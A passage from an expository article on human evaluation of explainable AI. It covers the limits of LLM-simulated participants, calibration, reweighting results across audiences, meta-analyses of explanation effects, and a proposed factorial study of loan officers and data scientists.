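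Kenny and colleagues repeated each task, usually collecting between 77 and 416 answers from a model in each condition. Those answers are not equivalent to answers from that many people. Human scores vary because one person's answers differ from case to case and because people differ from each other in characteristics such as knowledge and attention. A model's answers also vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, but, as Kenny and colleagues point out, this does not establish that the variation resembles the differences between people. A narrow interval therefore shows that the model's ranking is stable, but not that it is close to the human ranking.

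Differences between people matter most when an explanation helps some and harms others. In the earlier example of two banks, a detailed explanation helped loan officers with statistical training and misled the rest. A stand-in that gave only an average answer could not have revealed this difference.

Researchers could ask a model to play each group in turn, but *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that give reason for caution. Simulated answers tend to vary less than human ones, and can be less accurate for older people and disadvantaged groups. They can also resemble what outsiders expect of a group more than what its members say. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to test simulated users of AI agents, and concluded that the simulations were unreliable proxies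 for human users. Job-seekers with little formal education, whom studies of contestability have largely missed, may be among the hardest people to simulate.

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and shallow judgement in the model. They present this as a case study of the difficulties of simulation rather than a general conclusion about it, which seems right because they tested one older model on one task.

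### False winners and corrected estimates

A ranking almost always puts one explanation first, even when none of them helps. The fraud analysts described earlier saw five kinds of explanation, and none improved their decisions. If the merchant had used a stand-in to rank the five, it would still have picked one as the best. Hullman and colleagues cite a project by Cui and colleagues that repeated 156 published experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Because explanations often make no measurable difference to decisions, a stand-in that tends to find effects where people show none has a serious weakness.

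Estimates based on a language model's answers can be wrong even when most of the individual answers are accurate. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an estimate based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when errors differ systematically between the groups or conditions a study compares, which also makes a stand-in reverse a ranking.

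Hullman and colleagues accept simulation for exploratory work, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing which designs to test on people. Kenny and colleagues recommend it for similar purposes, but only as a supplement to user studies. For firm conclusions, Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration, which uses a smaller set of human answers to correct a larger set of simulated ones.

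Suppose language models stand in for people and answer 2,000 questions, and an explanation raises their accuracy by 10 points. People answer a random 200 of the same questions. The explanation raises people's accuracy by 3 points on these 200 questions and the models' by 9. The models' gain is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 10 − 6 = 4 points. This estimate is more precise than one from the 200 human answers alone if the models' answers correlate strongly with people's across questions. Otherwise, the models' answers add little precision.

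The correction applies only to the population that supplied the human answers. Crowd workers' answers can show how much simulated crowd workers differ from real ones, but a hospital that wants to know how dermatologists would respond still has to recruit dermatologists.

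## How to judge whether a result carries over

A hospital choosing an explanation method will rarely find a study of doctors like its own, doing the same work with the same software, so it has to decide whether results from elsewhere would apply. This is a question of external validity, which methodologists usually divide into variation in people, settings, treatments and outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines, applies that division to trials that randomly assign some participants to receive an AI. Nobody has yet checked whether following the whole set improves research, but most of the advice comes from long practice in medicine and psychology.

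### Four ways a new setting can differ

In a trial of explanations, the explanation is the treatment, so a reader can ask how the trial's people, tasks, settings, explanations and outcomes differ from those in the case they are considering.

The features to look for in people are moderators, which change the size or direction of an effect. According to the trial guidelines, domain expertise and AI literacy are likely to be the strongest moderators, so researchers should measure both before assigning participants to groups. If an AI helps novices a great deal but doesn't help experts, a trial made up mainly of novices is poor evidence of how much the AI would help a firm of experts.

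Tasks and settings can differ in length, stakes and the mix of cases. The fraud analysts described earlier got different results from similar explanations when the share of fraudulent orders fell from 50% to 15% and other conditions also changed.

The explanation may differ between the study and the new setting even if it has the same name. A SHAP chart with six bars reads differently from one with 60, and a language model's rationales can change whenever the supplier updates the model. The AI's accuracy also matters because it determines how many errors there are to catch.

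The outcome a study measures may differ from the one the hospital cares about, as when the study measures satisfaction and the hospital cares about missed cancers. The study may also be too short. A one-hour experiment can't show whether doctors still read the heat maps after three months, or whether they diagnose less well once the heat maps are removed.

The trial guidelines include a check for overclaiming. A sound claim should fit into one sentence that names the population, the task, what people received, the comparison group, the outcome, the period, and the size and uncertainty of the effect. For the pension study described earlier, most of that sentence would read: "Among US adults choosing pension ages for imaginary people, those who had practised with actionable explanations made errors about half a year smaller than those given placebic ones, in a test straight after practice."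 This claim doesn't cover financial advisers, real pensions or performance a month later.

The guidelines concern the effect of access to an AI, so the natural control group has no AI. They need one adjustment for trials of explanations, where the control group should have the AI but no explanations.

### Reweighting a result

If only the mix of people differs, simple arithmetic can sometimes carry a result over. Suppose that, compared with an AI-only control, an explanation lowers novices' accuracy by 4 percentage points and raises experts' accuracy by 3. As with the two banks described earlier, the average effect depends on the share of each group:

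| | Novices | Experts | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study sample | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 3 = −3.3 |
| Hospital department | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 3 = +1.6 |

A department that read only the study's average would reject an explanation that should help it. On average, the explanation helps when fewer than 43% of users are novices and does harm when more are.

This calculation, called reweighting, assumes that the effect within each group stays the same in the new setting, which may not be true. When the fraud analysts' results from the later experiment were reweighted to a sample with 50% fraud, they did not match the results of the earlier experiment, although the same three people took part in both.

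Reweighting also assumes that the researchers measured the traits that matter. Suppose the 3-point gain among experts is an average, in which the half who can read a feature-score chart gain 8 points and the half who can't lose 2. In the hospital department, only one expert in ten can read the chart. The experts there would lose 1 point on average, and the department as a whole would lose 1.6 points instead of gaining 1.6. Reweighting misses this because the researchers recorded domain expertise but not AI expertise.

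Finally, the sample must include reasonable numbers of both groups. Suppose the study had 200 participants, half of whom saw the explanation, and that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 180 novices and 20 experts, the 95% interval for the study's average effect runs from −6.1 to −0.5, which is fairly good evidence of harm in that sample. The interval for the department runs from −5.4 to +8.6, because the 20 experts' results make up four fifths of the weight in that estimate. With 100 novices and 100 experts, it would narrow to between −1.6 and +4.8. Researchers who want others to reuse their results should therefore recruit similar numbers from each group, even when one group is much rarer in practice.

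### When the audience and the task change together

No reweighting can help if each audience did a different task. Suppose novices chose between two diagnoses and lost 4 points, while experts had to name the disease and gained 3. The dermatology experiments on the public and family doctors had this structure. At least three accounts fit the invented results equally well:

| What makes the difference | Novices, two options | Novices, naming the disease | Experts, two options | Experts, naming the disease |
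|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | −4 | −4 | +3 | +3 |
| Task | −4 | +3 | −4 | +3 |
| Only the combination | −4 | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The study gives only the first and last columns of numbers, which are the same in every row. A hospital that wants its experts to choose between two diagnoses needs the third column, where the result could be a gain of 3 or a loss of 4. Recruiting ten times as many people would not help, because none of them would be in the missing groups.

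The same problem can affect a whole literature. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) tried to work out why nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias gave domain experts tasks that resembled their own work. Both audience and task differed, so this comparison can't show which one mattered.

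The remaining studies are more informative. In two of them, people with domain expertise, such as medical students, did tasks outside their normal work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. They also showed automation bias. In three others, experts did realistic tasks and showed only weak automation bias. (These groups add up to ten studies rather than nine.) Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that participants' lack of incentive to check the AI's advice may be one large cause of automation bias. They do not rule out expertise as a factor, and elsewhere in the survey they suggest that differences in knowledge lie behind many of the contradictions between studies.

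The point about incentives is plausible, but only two studies help separate the effect of incentives from that of expertise. Most of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present. The comparison also includes no study of lay people making a real decision of their own, such as whether to have a mole removed. If such people checked the AI's advice carefully, that would be much better evidence that incentives matter apart from expertise.

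### What the pooled studies show

Pooling many experiments should make a result less dependent on any one audience or task. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In 68 comparisons covering 7,706 people, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16) over AI support without explanations. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 points, that is a gain of less than 1 point. Compared with people who had no AI, the gain was 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit came from the AI's predictions.

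Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which reflects flaws such as a poor description of how researchers assigned people to groups. The average effect was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk, and the differences were statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero.

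The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature scores and similar displays, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. This is only weak evidence that the types are equally good, because the interval for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21) includes both a useful gain and a noticeable loss.

The analysis can't show whether expertise matters. An earlier version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), was meant to test AI literacy as a moderator, but too few of its 14 papers had measured it. The analysis two years later covered almost twice as many articles, but most studies still did not report AI literacy.

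The analysis also cannot show whether purpose matters, because Haag kept it almost constant to make the studies comparable. He excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output or saw explanations only before or after the task, as in teaching. The remaining tasks were classification, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether a borrower will repay. The average of 0.09 therefore applies only to supporting decisions, not to repairing a model or contesting a refusal.

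Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments in 74 papers. They tested explanation and type of participant as moderators, and neither was significant. But the experiments with explanations could differ from those without in many other ways, and type of participant is only a rough guide to expertise.

In a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 effects, and got a different result. Working with an AI improved people's performance more when the AI gave explanations, and crowd workers gained less than other participants. These gains are measured against people working alone, so they don't isolate the effect of the explanations, and the studies with explanations may also have had better AI systems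 or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore call the findings exploratory. The findings still weaken any argument that the earlier null results settled the matter.

| | Haag, 2026 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares explanations with an AI-only control? | Yes | No | No |
| Result for explanations | Gain of 0.09 | No significant difference | Larger gains over people working alone |
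| Was expertise a moderator? | Not tested | Tested only type of participant, not significant | Tested only roughly: crowd workers gained less |
| Was purpose a moderator? | Not tested, mostly held constant | Not tested | Not tested |

### How an average can hide opposite effects

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) suggested that researchers might pay less attention to explanations, because on average explanations did not affect how well people and AI worked together. That doesn't follow if explanations help some people and harm others. The paper acknowledges that factors such as explanation and type of AI may interact, and that it included too few studies to detect this.

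Their main result shows how much an average can hide. People working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. But where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments illustrates this, using the same screen, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI scored by itself. These figures concern AI help as a whole, but how a person's skill compares with the AI's is close to what domain expertise means in practice.

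An explanation can also have opposite effects on the same person. If it raises their accuracy by 3 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 9 when the AI is wrong, the average effect is zero for an AI that is right 75% of the time.

Studies can agree on an average effect even when explanations help some people and harm others. In Haag's comparison with AI-only controls, about half of the variation between studies was more than chance would produce, and this fell to 15% once he removed five unusual results. This agreement doesn't show that explanations have roughly the same small effect on everyone, because each study contributes an average over its own participants. If every study had recruited 43% novices in the earlier example, each would have found an effect of about zero, although novices lost 4 points and experts gained 3. Only results broken down by type of person can reveal this,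 which is a good reason for researchers to publish anonymous data on each participant.

### Who takes part and what researchers report

Such a breakdown requires researchers to recruit the relevant people and record what they know. Only 12 of the 41 papers that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed tested a system on the domain experts it was meant for (their methods section counts 37 studies, so the total is uncertain). The rest mostly used crowd workers or data analysts. Many papers described some of their participants' expertise, but usually by asking them to rate themselves. Self-ratings are unreliable; the data scientists described earlier, for example, were confident about charts they misread.

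*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies. Researchers reported how much participants knew about the subject in 57 of them, and how much participants knew about AI in only 34. Readers therefore can't reweight the results of nearly three quarters of the studies for an audience with more or less AI expertise, even with all the data.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that most researchers did not assess participants' knowledge of AI, and that only nine of 116 groups of participants had both medical and AI knowledge. The studies averaged 34.5 users. Dividing that many people between two audiences and two versions of a system would leave about nine in each group, too few to detect any but a very large difference.

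*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that many papers with user studies did not disclose participants' expertise, education or relationship to the researchers. That relationship matters because a colleague who wants the project to succeed is a poor substitute for a sceptical customer. Many papers also relied on college students, and some had only two or three domain experts.

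Ziadeh and Knoche want researchers to report three kinds of expertise, adding skill in data analysis to domain and AI expertise. This seems useful for feature scores, since a doctor may know nothing about neural networks and still be good at reading charts. They suggest education, role, certificates and years of experience as evidence of expertise, though they admit that these may not reflect what a person knows. They also recommend repeating existing studies with a different audience. This would take little work, because the materials already exist, and the task would stay the same when the audience changes.

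The surveyed studies reported even less about their tasks than about their participants. Only one reported how complex its data were, and only one reported how clear-cut its cases were. People may ignore an explanation when the answer is obvious but study it closely when the evidence conflicts, so a result from mostly obvious cases could badly underestimate the explanation's effect on difficult ones.

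### What fact sheets and evaluation cards record

Standard forms could make these details harder to leave out. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposed a sheet for every explanation method, covering its technical requirements, operation, usability, safety and validation. In the audience entry, developers state how much background knowledge a user needs and whether it is knowledge of machine learning or of the subject. The function entry lists the intended uses, such as supporting decisions, debugging a model or demonstrating fairness.

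The sheet therefore records purpose and audience, but mainly the intended ones. A developer could name doctors as the audience and then, under validation, describe an experiment with crowd workers. Sokol and Flach want validation to take place in a setting like the intended one, but no entry requires the developer to explain a mismatch. The sheet also describes a method as a whole, although purpose and audience can differ between studies of that method. It would be more useful to report each result with the audience and purpose of the study it came from.

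*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) presents a form for describing measures of explanation quality rather than explanation methods. Researchers who propose a new measure would state which property it is meant to capture, which of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels it belongs to, what it assumes, how a method could score well without being better, and when the measure is known to fail.

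Their completed example covers a common test of faithfulness, in which a computer hides the features that an explanation ranks highest, one after another, and tracks how the model's confidence changes. The card includes a warning that hiding parts of a photograph creates unnatural images, so confidence may fall because the picture looks strange and not because an important feature has gone. This warning is useful to a reader comparing two heat-map methods.

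But the card has no line for purpose or audience. It records audience only through the level of evaluation, which would not distinguish students from patients. Researchers address purpose mainly when two measures disagree, because they must then say which property matters more for the intended use, such as the safety audit in the example.

This omission matters because a laboratory could complete every line of the card for a measure that has never predicted a benefit to anyone. Gipiškis and Kurasova describe the card as a minimum standard, so two lines could be added, one for the purposes for which the measure has predicted a real outcome and one for the audiences in those studies. For many measures, the accurate entry would be "none so far". The trial guidelines, which Gipiškis also worked on, already require researchers to define their population by domain expertise and AI literacy, and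 the audience line could use the same wording.

### A design that could measure transfer

Better forms can only record what researchers have tested. To test directly whether results carry over, researchers would need to vary audience and purpose separately in one experiment and keep the explanations the same.

A bank could do this with loan officers and data scientists. Half of each profession, chosen at random, would decide on loan applications. The other half would look for ten faults that the researchers had planted in the loan model. Within each half, the researchers would randomly assign people to see feature scores, similar past cases or only the model's prediction. Two audiences, two purposes and three displays make 12 groups. Everyone would use the same model and applications, and would first take short tests of their knowledge of lending and AI.

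The invented figures below show what the results might look like. Each is a gain over the AI-only control for the same audience and purpose.

| Audience and purpose | Feature scores | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers deciding | −1 point of accuracy | +3 points of accuracy |
| Data scientists deciding | +3 points of accuracy | +2 points of accuracy |
| Loan officers finding faults | +0.2 faults | +1.0 faults |
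| Data scientists finding faults | +1.5 faults | +2.0 faults |

Data scientists make slightly better decisions with feature scores than with similar cases. A conventional research programme would miss this, because it would test data scientists only on finding faults and loan officers only on decisions, to match their jobs. Similar cases would do best in both tests, so the bank might wrongly conclude that they are best for everyone. For finding faults, the explanations rank in the same order for both audiences, although the gains differ in size.

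A gain of 3 points of accuracy can't be compared with a gain of one fault, because the units are different. The researchers can instead compare how the explanations rank across purposes, and can compare the gains themselves across audiences with the same purpose. They should also decide in advance the largest difference they would treat as no difference in practice, say 1 point. Otherwise, a study too small to detect any difference would look like proof that the result carries over.

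The main obstacle to testing whether a result carries over is the number of participants needed. A simple comparison of one explanation with a control needs about 350 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a difference in effect of the same size between two audiences takes about four times as many, or roughly 1,400 for each purpose. The trial guidelines give the same ratio. An effect of 0.3 is also optimistic, and at Haag's average of 0.09, even the simple comparison would need about 3,900 people.

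Researchers can reduce these numbers by having each person judge more applications. If everyone judges 48 instead of 12, the part of the noise that comes from chance in their answers falls by half. Researchers can also choose explanations that earlier studies suggest will differ widely between audiences, since large differences are easier to detect and matter more to a bank.

The design has two weaknesses that recruiting more participants would not fix. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be loan officers, so a difference between the audiences might come from age, pay or motivation. Loan officers and data scientists also differ in both kinds of expertise. The tests beforehand can help separate their effects only if some loan officers know about AI and some data scientists know about lending. Comparing experienced loan officers with trainees would isolate domain expertise better but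 provide less evidence about AI expertise.

If researchers reword an explanation for each audience, they can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the people or the display. But a display designed for data scientists may fail with loan officers because of problems that a little rewording would fix, and a sensible bank would give the two groups different screens. Researchers could test an adapted version as well as the identical one to measure how much the rewording helps.

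If money is short, it would be better to drop one of the explanations than the least realistic groups, such as data scientists approving loans. Without those groups, audience and purpose would again change together. With a single explanation and a control, the bank could still learn whether a gain carries over, though not whether a ranking of explanations does.
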